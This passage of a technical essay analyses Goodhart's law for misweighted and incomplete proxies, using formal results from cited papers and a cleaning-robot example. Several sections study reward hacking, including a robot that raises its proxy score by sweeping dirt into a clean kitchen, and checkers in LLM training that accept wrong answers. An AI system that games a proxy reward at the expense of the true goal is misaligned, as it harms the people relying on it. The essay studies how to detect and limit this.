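Choosing the highest scorer is an extreme case of using a proxy to select options with very high scores. Goodhart's law is a warning about this. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

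El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, express the law mathematically by writing the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which they mostly assume is independent of the goal. They then keep only the options that score above a threshold and study how the goal changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on the tails of the goal's and the discrepancy's distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

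- **Normal goal and normal discrepancy:** the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but very slowly.
- **Bounded goal and power-law discrepancy:** a power law makes extreme values much more common than a normal distribution does. The average goal first rises with the threshold, then falls back to what it would be without any selection, because a very high score now shows only that the discrepancy is large.
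- **Power laws for both:** if the goal has the thicker tail, the measure remains excellent. If the discrepancy has a much thicker tail, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

In the second case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even a measure with a correlation of .9 can be counterproductive for selecting fewer than the top 49% of options, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of .99995. By that standard, x + y would be a poor way to choose even the better half of the options when true utility is 3x + y.

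But those figures assume an independent discrepancy, and a misweighted proxy doesn't have one. If we subtract 3x + y from x + y, the discrepancy is −2x. It is most negative when x is high, which is also when true utility tends to be high. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study discrepancies that depend on the goal, and distinguish these outcomes:

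- **No Goodhart:** the measure stays informative, and the goal approaches its highest value.
- **Benign:** the measure stops being informative among top scorers, but the goal still approaches its highest value.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its highest value.
- **Strong:** the goal approaches its lowest value.

They prove that the outcome is benign if the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. Our example meets this condition when x and y are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, because true utility has a variance of 10 and the discrepancy has a variance of 4. Their formula implies that when the threshold is high, raising it by one point adds about 2 points to expected true utility. But the correlation between proxy and utility falls from .89 over all options to .53 among the top 1% and .42 among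 the top one in ten thousand. The proxy is therefore worse at ranking the top scorers against one another, although they are better on average than the options below them.

If the features are normal, we can recover the independent model by rescaling the proxy. Multiplying the proxy by 2.5 doesn't change its ranking, and the discrepancy becomes 1.5y − 0.5x. This is uncorrelated with true utility, 3x + y, and therefore independent of it, since the two are jointly normal. The discrepancy's standard deviation is 0.5 times that of true utility, and 0.5 is also the CV of the true weights.

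Positive weights do not guarantee a good outcome when there are more than two features, even if the features are all normally distributed. Suppose y and z correlate .9 with each other and −.6 with x, and true utility is 20x + y + z. A high unweighted sum usually comes from high y and z, which tend to go with low x, so each extra point on the sum lowers expected true utility by about 0.6. The variance condition fails here because the discrepancy has a slightly larger variance than the goal.

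With thicker tails, the guarantee from earlier in this section becomes useful. If features are never negative, true utility is at least the smallest true weight times the proxy score. Suppose y follows a power law and x does not, so that a score of 1,000 on x + y comes almost entirely from y. True utility is then at least 1,000. It would have been 3,000 if the score had come from x, so selecting by the proxy may be wasteful. But a strong Goodhart effect is impossible here, however thick the tails are, because true utility rises without limit if the scores do.

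If the features have upper limits, selecting by the proxy can give a weak outcome. On the quarter circle, the option with the highest proxy score has a true utility of 28.3, and further selection by the proxy will not raise it to 31.6.

Allowing features to be negative removes this protection completely. For any goal G and any measure M, let x = (G − M)/2 and y = (3M − G)/2, so that 3x + y equals G and x + y equals M. Every failure of a measure can therefore be written as a case of using x + y in place of 3x + y. In the worst failures, a high score comes from a very large y and a very negative x, which largely cancel in the proxy but not in true utility.

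El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a failure, in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls without limit. This can happen even with a correlation very close to 1, because the variance of the discrepancy can be as small as we like.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give another, in which the goal is always positive and large discrepancies are more likely when the goal is small. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail, whereas thicker tails are more dangerous when the discrepancy is independent of the goal. So we have to know which options have the large discrepancies, as well as how thick the tails are.

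A wrong weight can also do far more damage in a nonlinear formula than in a sum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose taste shifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, but the measure gives the user's original taste a weight of 50 instead of the correct 5. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between measure and goal was .8. The version that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among all versions was 56,539.

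## When raising the unweighted sum can lower true utility

The last section measured how much worse the proxy's choice is than the best available option. A stricter question is whether raising the proxy score can leave someone worse off than before. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this question for reinforcement learning, and one of its examples uses an unweighted sum.

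In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for how to act in each situation, and some of its actions may be random. A reward function assigns points to what happens, and a policy's expected reward is the average total it would earn. The true reward corresponds to true utility, and the proxy reward is the one the designer writes down.

Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in that set in strictly opposite orders. Switching between those two policies in one direction then raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the functions are unhackable. A tie under one function doesn't count as a disagreement.

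### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. A reward of [1, 1.5, 2] gives 1 point for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 1] counts the clean rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | If true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] | If true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
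| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, cleaning more rooms is always better than cleaning fewer, whichever rooms they are, so the proxy is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, which total 2.5. The proxy still ranks cleaning those two rooms higher, so the true reward and the proxy are a hackable pair.

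Whether this reversal does harm depends on the state of the house. If every room is dirty, any cleaning helps. But suppose the kitchen is already clean, and the robot can clean the other two rooms by sweeping their dirt into it. Doing so raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, the same move would raise the true reward from 2 to 2.5.

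Skalse and colleagues also define a special case of unhackability called simplification. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses nothing. The proxy [1, 1, 1] simplifies [1, 1.5, 2] because it depends only on how many rooms the robot cleans. It doesn't simplify [1, 1, 2], although that pair is also unhackable. Under [1, 1, 2], the kitchen is worth as much as the attic and bedroom together, and the proxy breaks this tie.

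Unhackability works in both directions, so [1, 1.5, 2] would also be a safe proxy for [1, 1, 1]. But two reward functions can each be unhackable with a third and not with each other. For example, [1, 1, 1] is unhackable with both [1, 1.5, 2] and [2, 1.5, 1], but those two are not unhackable with each other, because one gives the attic more weight than the kitchen and the other gives it less. Two people with opposite priorities could therefore both accept the same unweighted sum.

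### A test for any number of rooms

Skalse and colleagues find no simple rule for when a general proxy fails, and conclude that one has to compare sets of rooms. Their definition does imply a simple rule for an unweighted sum. If every room's true weight is positive, the proxy fails exactly when some set of rooms is worth more than a larger set.

1. The hardest case for the proxy compares the k most valuable rooms with the k + 1 least valuable. Making the larger set any bigger would only raise its value.
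2. Raising k by one adds the next most valuable room to one set and the next least valuable room to the other. Until the sets meet in the middle, this can only help the smaller set.
3. Once they overlap, the shared rooms cancel out and the comparison is the same as one with a smaller k.

We therefore need to check only k = m, where m is (n − 1)/2 rounded down. The unweighted sum is safe exactly when the m largest weights total no more than the m + 1 smallest weights.

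For three rooms, m is 1, so the proxy is safe only if the most valuable room is worth no more than the other two together. For two rooms, m is 0 and the proxy is always safe. In the running example, x + y would be a safe proxy for 3x + y if x and y could each be only 0 or 1, like a room that is either dirty or clean. It failed for options A and B because x and y could take other values, which allowed an exchange of two units of x for three of y.

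The test gets much harder to pass as the number of rooms grows. Suppose there are n = 2m + 1 rooms, with weights that start at a and rise by d from each room to the next. The m largest weights then total no more than the m + 1 smallest only if a is at least m²d. The largest weight exceeds the smallest by 2md, so if the weights pass the test, this difference is at most 2/m of the smallest weight.

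| Rooms | m | Most by which the largest weight can exceed the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 200% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% |
| 11 | 5 | 40% |
| 101 | 50 | 4% |

With 101 rooms, the weights have to be almost equal for the proxy to pass this test. Wilks proved that adding features that rise and fall together brings a weighted and an unweighted sum closer on average, but adding them also creates more combinations in which small errors can add up. A proxy can therefore have a correlation of nearly 1 with the true reward and still fail.

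### Why chance makes every wrong weight hackable

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. Now suppose it can act at random, and the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], for which the proxy was safe. One policy cleans the attic and bedroom with probability .6 and otherwise does nothing. Another always cleans the kitchen.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
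| Attic and bedroom with probability .6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen every time | 1 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the random policy higher, although its true reward is lower. The pair is now hackable.

Chance has this effect because a policy's expected reward depends only on how likely the robot is to clean each room. These probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the robot can trade a chance of cleaning one room for a chance of cleaning another in any ratio. For example, if it cleaned the attic 1.5 percentage points more often and the kitchen one point less often, the proxy would rise by .005 and the true reward would fall by .005. Such a trade exists whenever the two sets of weights are not proportional (see the section on wrong weights).

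Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version of this as their Theorem 1. In a task with many steps, they describe a policy by its visit counts, meaning how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. Expected reward is the sum of these counts weighted by the reward function. In this sense, any wrong reward function is a misweighted proxy, even if its designer left out something important.

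The theorem applies to any set of policies that allows small changes to the action probabilities in every direction. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same expected reward.

The proof is geometric. True reward and proxy reward are both weighted sums of visit counts, so the visit counts that give the same value of either one lie on a flat surface. If the two surfaces through a policy cross at an angle, some nearby points are above one and below the other. The set of policies leaves room in every direction around that policy, so some policy has those visit counts, and moving to it raises one reward and lowers the other. This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide, which means that any two policies that tie on one reward also tie on the other. The two rewards then rank all policies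 in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

The theorem applies even to the set of policies whose reward is within some small amount of the best possible. It also applies to the set of policies that are almost deterministic, meaning that they choose one action nearly all the time in each situation. Both sets leave room for small adjustments.

### Finite sets of policies

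Theorem 1 doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. For finite sets, Theorem 2 shows the opposite, that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

To prove it, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true weights into their negatives. This must eventually reverse some strict preference, and a preference becomes a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, nothing has reversed, so the weights at that point are a safe proxy. Suppose we change only the kitchen's weight in the robot example, where the true weights are [1, 1.5, 2]. The kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together if we raise its weight to 2.5, and with the bedroom alone if we lower it to 1.5. Any weight in between gives the same ranking as the true reward.

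The theorem needs one more condition than the original paper gives. The path from the true weights to their negatives must avoid any reward that is constant over all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is impossible if the visit counts all lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two policies. For example, if the robot must either clean the kitchen or clean the other two rooms, any proxy that isn't constant must rank these two options correctly or reverse them.

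Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies differ, and let Z be the number of independent directions between policies with equal true reward. Theorem 3 shows that a non-constant simplification exists exactly when Z is at most D − 2. The simplification must keep those policies tied, which leaves D − Z dimensions in which the weights can vary. Multiplying all the weights by the same number uses one of these, so the simplification needs at least one more.

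The robot's policies differ in three directions, one for each room. The reward [1, 1.5, 2] gives no two policies the same value, so Z is 0 and a simplification exists. With [1, 1, 1], ties between the single-room policies make Z equal to 2, which is too high for a simplification to exist. If all rooms are worth the same, nobody can simplify the reward further without making it constant.

(The printed theorem counts independent visit-count vectors instead of the differences between them, which makes D one too large. In the paper's own example with two states and four policies, the printed condition implies that a reward with one tie has a further simplification, but the paper's list of possible orderings contains none.)

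### Is the definition too strict?

By Theorem 1, almost every proxy is hackable once policies can be randomized, including proxies that do almost no harm. If 101 rooms have weights that rise evenly from 1 to 1.1, and policies are not randomized, the weights fail the test because the 50 most valuable rooms are worth more (53.8) than the 51 least valuable (52.3). But that difference of 1.5 is the largest loss that any reversal can cause. If we picked two sets of rooms by tossing a coin for each room, the chance that the proxy would rank them in the wrong order would be less than one in ten million.

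A hackable proxy can still lead to the best possible policy. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] and nothing stops the robot from cleaning the whole house, both the proxy and the true reward are highest when it does. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified only if its best policy earns less true reward than the best policy overall. By that standard, [1, 1, 1] is not misspecified here. It would be if the robot's battery lasted only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, because the proxy would be higher for cleaning the other two.

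Skalse and colleagues use a strict definition because training often stops short of the best policy and can suddenly find a very different one. They therefore make no assumption about which policies it will pass through, so an unhackable proxy is safe whatever path training takes. But they concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy may never cause any trouble in practice. They also note that it treats two kinds of disagreement alike. A policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward is dangerous because training selects for high proxy rewards, while a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually just a missed opportunity. Their example of the second kind is a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which it is very unlikely to discover how to do.

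The original definition requires only that two policies exist, one of which scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than the other. Training may never move from one to the other. Later writers sometimes attribute a stronger claim to the definition. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering cases where optimising a proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

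Hackability does not show whether the outcome is good or bad overall, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. To judge that, they compare the outcome with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the AI system. If the house would otherwise stay dirty, a robot that can only clean does no harm under any positive weights, but one that sweeps dirt into a clean kitchen can. To measure how much harm is done, they add a lower reference point, the value of a world whose condition is unrelated to what people want. The further an outcome falls from the baseline towards that point, the closer it is to a catastrophe.

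### Allowing small or unlikely reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax their definition. An approximate version would ignore reversals that change the true reward by no more than some amount ε. In the example with 101 rooms, setting ε to 1.5 would make the proxy acceptable. A probabilistic version would depend on how many pairs of policies the proxy misranks, or how likely those pairs are to come up in training.

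*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the approximate version for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the program's model of its environment is wrong. A reversal counts only if the gap between the two policies exceeds ε in both the model and reality. The paper proves that no such reversal can occur if the program doesn't plan too far ahead, and uses the size of the model's errors to calculate how far ahead it can safely plan. This result doesn't apply to wrong weights, which can cause a large reversal in a single step. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], always cleaning the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen 99% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, but its true reward is lower by .98.

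One way to account for which policies training is likely to reach is to consider only those it passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this for programs that learn from an automatic checker of their answers. It defines hacking as a change between two points in training where the checker accepts more answers but fewer are correct. This definition is much closer to what people worry about, but it describes one training run and can't guarantee that the next will be safe.

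In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with two measurements. One is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of the rewards that can't affect how policies rank. The other is how far the true reward falls from its peak as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. This drop was greater than zero in 19.3% of their experiments. For the cleaning robot, the angle between [1, 1, 1] and the true reward is 15° if the kitchen is worth 2 and 25° if it is worth 3. Both pairs are hackable when randomised policies are allowed, so the angle distinguishes two cases that the strict definition doesn't.

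### Definitions based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the strict definition "clearly too restrictive" and starts from how people choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as how people drive, and picks a reward that goes with good outcomes under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy and requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under it. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

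Suppose the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, and the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3]. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then .91. Optimising the proxy leads the robot to clean all three rooms, which doubles the true reward from 2.75 to 5.5. The proxy isn't hackable in this sense, though it is in the strict sense.

The limited battery changes this. Suppose the base policy usually cleans the kitchen but sometimes does something else.

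| Rooms cleaned | How often under the base policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 10% | 2 | 2.5 |
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between proxy and true reward is .62, mostly because both are zero when the robot does nothing. But the policy with the highest proxy reward always cleans the attic and bedroom. Its true reward is 2.5, less than the base policy's average of 2.65, so this is hacking even by the looser definition.

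Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and we measure gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. The base policy cleans the attic and bedroom a tenth of the time and the new policy always does, so χ² is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. The formula gives a lower bound of 2.49 on the true reward, just below the actual 2.5.

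A possible remedy is to maximise the right-hand side of the limit instead of the proxy alone. In this example, the resulting policy is never idle. It cleans the kitchen about 73% of the time and the other two rooms about 27%, for a true reward of 2.86. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties of this kind also worked in their simulations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea by training policies against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

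Weakening the penalty in the robot example first raises the true reward and then lowers it. At first, the robot uses its idle time to clean the attic and bedroom more often, and the true reward climbs to 2.9. Once no idle time is left, it can clean those rooms more often only by neglecting the kitchen, and the true reward falls towards 2.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold and proves that, under general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger.

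Whether a policy counts as a success depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy in the table did nothing 40% of the time and cleaned the kitchen only 50% of the time, it would average 1.75. Always cleaning the attic and bedroom would then count as a success, even though the robot would behave as before and the kitchen would still be dirty. Marklund and colleagues therefore object that doing worse than a base policy isn't necessarily harmful, since the base policy may be good. They add that comparing against a single base policy can't distinguish a policy that falls just short of it from one that does far worse.

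## How leaving features out differs from weighting them wrongly

A subset proxy gives the features it leaves out a weight of zero, which is an extreme case of wrong weights. It differs from other wrong weights because even a small positive weight makes the proxy fall when the feature falls. With a weight of zero the proxy doesn't change, so someone who maximises it can sacrifice the omitted feature without lowering the score.

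### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens when features compete for the same resources. In its model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a person who cares about several features.

- True utility rises whenever any feature rises.
- Every feature uses up some of a shared budget, so once the budget is spent, more of one feature means less of another.
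- Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- The robot's proxy depends on only some of the features, and the robot keeps raising it towards the highest score the budget allows.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, which gives a true utility of 20. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

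Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. Maximising the proxy can take the system through the best allocation, but it ends with 7.07 each of revenue and engagement, no diversity or well-being, and a true utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and true utility ended below its starting value whichever two features the proxy included.

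Their Theorem 1 is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. To see why, suppose diversity is still above its floor. The robot can lower it slightly, which frees some of the budget without changing the proxy. It can then spend that budget on ad revenue, which raises the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that a system maximising a function of some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this isn't obvious when the variables in the objective only need to take ordinary values. The theorem avoids this objection by assuming that more of a named feature always raises the proxy. It also needs the shared budget, because the robot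 would gain nothing by lowering diversity if diversity had a separate budget.

Having omitted features at their floors isn't necessarily bad, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is. Under this condition, maximising any subset proxy eventually takes true utility down to any given level or below, if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. This result holds exactly when, for each level u, the feasible states with a true utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must make the state either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the condition to hold where returns diminish or further gains take increasing resources, because an exchange between features that is worthwhile at first then becomes harmful while the proxy keeps rising.

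(The recommender example meets the compactness condition, but true utility settles at 14.1 however low the floors are. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The model's general assumptions rule out such a cost function.)

### The case against maximising proxies

Neth uses the model to argue against maximising proxies in general:

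1. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its floor.
2. It is bad if every omitted feature is at its floor.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

Theorem 1 supplies the first premise. Compactness is supposed to support the second, but Neth finds it too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because the harm depends on how low the features can fall. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best state has 3.32 of each feature, which gives a utility of 6.64. Maximising x alone leads to 4.25 of x and none of y. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting state is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases.

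Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can't fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states isn't compact because it extends downward without limit. For example, we could use an S-shaped curve to map x + y to values between 0 and 1 without changing how any two states rank. Maximising x would be just as bad a policy as before, but compactness would fail.

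Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest attainable true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every attainable state where it is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a worse state than doing nothing. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only knowing how states rank, so neither needs utility to be measurable on a numerical scale. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if it reduced their significance to the minimum,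 no number of papers would make up for the loss.

This argument depends mainly on Actual Balance, the condition that the world would be worse than now with the omitted feature at its floor. Given that condition, the conclusion follows from Theorem 1, so we have to check the condition case by case. In Neth's example, it holds for someone at (3, 3) and fails for someone at (2, 2). The results also concern only where the process ends, and Neth notes that they don't show how soon the damage starts.

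Neth concludes that decision theory faces a dilemma. A "broad" utility function, which covers everything we care about, is too complicated to write down and use. A "narrow" one, such as money, is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually does harm. Neth thinks effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis are therefore often self-defeating in the long run, to the extent that they maximise narrow metrics.

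This argument covers subset proxies. An appendix extends it to proxies that use a different feature from the one that matters, since Theorem 1 doesn't require true utility to rise with the features in the proxy. But the argument doesn't cover x + y as a stand-in for αx + βy. That proxy omits nothing, so the first premise doesn't apply. An unweighted sum of everything that matters also fits neither side of the dilemma, because it is broad but still easy to write down. This only helps someone who can measure every feature and lacks just the weights, though, and Neth's main reason for studying subset proxies is that we often can't measure every feature.

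### The two errors side by side

Suppose x + y can be at most 10 and true utility is 4√x + y. The first units of x add a lot of utility and later ones add less. x cannot be negative, but y can fall as low as −b, like a bank balance with a credit limit of b. The best point is (4, 6), where true utility is 14 and a slight increase in x would add as much utility as the equal decrease in y would remove.

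One proxy leaves out y and uses x alone. The other is the unweighted sum √x + y, although the true weights are 4 for √x and 1 for y.

Maximising x lowers y to b and gives a true utility of 4√(10 − b) + b. As long as b is below 9.75, maximising √x + y leads to the point (0.25, 9.75), where true utility is 11.75.

| Floor of y | Best true utility | From maximising x | From maximising √x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
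| 6 | 14 | 14 | 11.75 |
| 0 | 14 | 12.65 | 11.75 |
| −2.25 | 14 | 11.75 | 11.75 |
| −10 | 14 | 7.89 | 11.75 |
| −90 | 14 | −50 | 11.75 |

The misweighted proxy always loses 2.25, because it leads to the same point wherever the floor is. The loss from leaving out y grows without limit as the floor drops, because true utility keeps falling too. But for any floor between −2.25 and 9.75, leaving y out loses less than including it with the wrong weight. At a floor of 6, the subset proxy leads to the best point, because the floor stops y from falling too far.

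Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the best attainable true utility minus the true utility the proxy delivers, and points out that it is also the most utility we should give up to find and use the true function. That limit is 2.25 units for someone using √x + y and 64 for someone using x with a floor of −90.

The worst-case guarantees for sums of features show the same contrast. The guaranteed share of the best utility, derived in the section on choosing the best option, falls to zero as any one of the proxy's weights approaches zero.

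### Where naming a feature fails to protect it

The proxy √x + y is safe because of the square root. If we use 1.1x + y instead, each unit moved from y to x along the budget line raises the proxy by 0.1, however little y is left. Maximizing the proxy therefore pushes y to its floor, just as if the proxy had left y out. With a floor of −90, true utility is again −50.

The weights of 1.1 and 1 are close to correct. At the best point, a unit of x is worth one unit of y, so the proxy's trade-off rate there is only 10% too high. Using the correct rate would not help, because x + y gives every point on the line the same score. Maximizing 0.9x + y puts the whole budget into y, which gives a true utility of 10. No linear proxy picks out the best point in this setting.

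Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, gives a similar example with a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It is 50.1% sure that its task is to spend time on the left square and 49.9% sure that it is to spend time on the right. If every turn counts the same, its best plan is to go left and stay there forever. If each further turn on a square counts for slightly less than the one before, and the value eventually shrinks towards nothing, its best plan is to keep returning to both squares.

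Some y is protected if, beyond some point, one more unit of x takes away more y than that unit adds to the proxy. On a straight budget line, each extra unit of x always takes away one unit of y, so the amount it adds to the proxy has to fall below 1 at some point. This happens in √x + y once x passes 0.25, but never in 1.1x + y. A curved edge to the set of attainable states can also protect y, because the amount of y lost for each extra unit of x then rises.

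Neth's limit of 20 on 2ˣ + 2ʸ is curved in this way, since each extra unit of x uses up twice as much of the limit as the last. Suppose true utility is 3x + y, as in the running example. Maximising the proxy x + y gives 3.32 of each feature and a true utility of 13.3, against a best possible 14.0, and lowering the floor of y doesn't change these figures. Maximising x alone gives a true utility of 12.7 if y can't go below zero and 3.0 if it can fall to −10. So on this curve, even a plain linear sum keeps every feature it includes from being pushed to its floor.

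Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition gives a general test if we apply it to the proxy instead of true utility. The proxy passes if, for every reachable score v, the feasible states scoring at least v form a closed and bounded set. It then has a highest feasible score even without floors, and once the floors are below the states that reach that score, lowering them further makes no difference. A subset proxy can never pass, since an omitted feature can fall without limit and leave the score unchanged. The proxy 1.1x + y also fails on the straight budget line.

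Passing the test limits the damage, but the damage can still be large. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) follow Neth's suggestion to study proxies that include every feature. They define a tradeoff proxy as any continuous function that rises with every feature true utility depends on, which includes unweighted sums but also much stranger functions. They prove that if the attainable states are bounded, there is at least one tradeoff proxy that, when maximised, leads to the worst point on the Pareto frontier.

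In their example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. It can spend its budget on a few excellent meals or on many poor ones. Under at least one tradeoff proxy, the highest-scoring plan serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely, even though more satisfaction would always raise the score.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a subset proxy, which omits some features, leads to a state on the Pareto frontier, because any state that dominated it would exceed the budget. So if the floors and the budget keep the attainable states bounded, then for every subset proxy there is a tradeoff proxy, which includes every feature but weights them wrongly, that does exactly as badly. However, omitting a feature guarantees that it ends up at its floor, while a wrong trade-off only makes this possible.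 Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such tradeoff proxies exist, and that estimating how likely they are would require assumptions about how people or training processes arrive at a proxy.

A linear proxy with slightly wrong weights leads to an extreme result mainly when the frontier is flat, as shown in the section on choosing the best option. On a quarter-circle frontier, the option that maximizes a linear proxy with positive weights is never at either end.

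### Where leaving a feature out does no harm

The cleaning robot from the last section can safely ignore a room in some houses. Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1, and the proxy [1, 1, 0] counts the attic and bedroom but leaves out the kitchen. To raise the proxy, the robot has to clean more of the counted rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. It can lose at most 1 by not cleaning the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. Skalse and colleagues contrast this with [1, 0, 0], which leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen. Under that proxy, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although those are together worth twice as much.

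A suggested rule of thumb is that an omission is harmless if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail in the proxy. This can fail. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the proxy gives the attic and bedroom their true weights but leaves out the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. But the proxy ranks cleaning the bedroom alone (1.5) above cleaning the attic and kitchen (1), although the true rewards are 1.5 and 1.8. If the included rooms have their true weights, the omission is safe exactly when the omitted rooms together are worth no more than the smallest difference between any two different scores the proxy can give. Here that difference is 0.5, which is less than the kitchen's 0.8.

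By this test, omitting rooms can be safer than counting them all equally. When the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is hackable, as the last section showed, but a proxy that counts only the kitchen is not, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

These omissions are safe because a room is either clean or dirty. If the robot can act at random, [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable as well. Cleaning the attic half the time then gets a higher proxy score than always cleaning the kitchen, but is worth half as much.

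The harm from leaving features out varies just as much in real decisions. Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, removed some features from models that analysts had built for problems such as energy planning and disaster management. The harm depended mainly on how the features were correlated, how closely the options competed and how unequal the weights were. The same factors determine the harm from wrong weights. If an omitted feature rises and falls with the ones in the proxy, someone choosing among existing options may lose very little by ignoring it.

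### Repairing an omission without measuring it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for an incomplete proxy. We can try them on the budget example, starting from (1, 8), where true utility is 12 and one unit of the budget is unspent.

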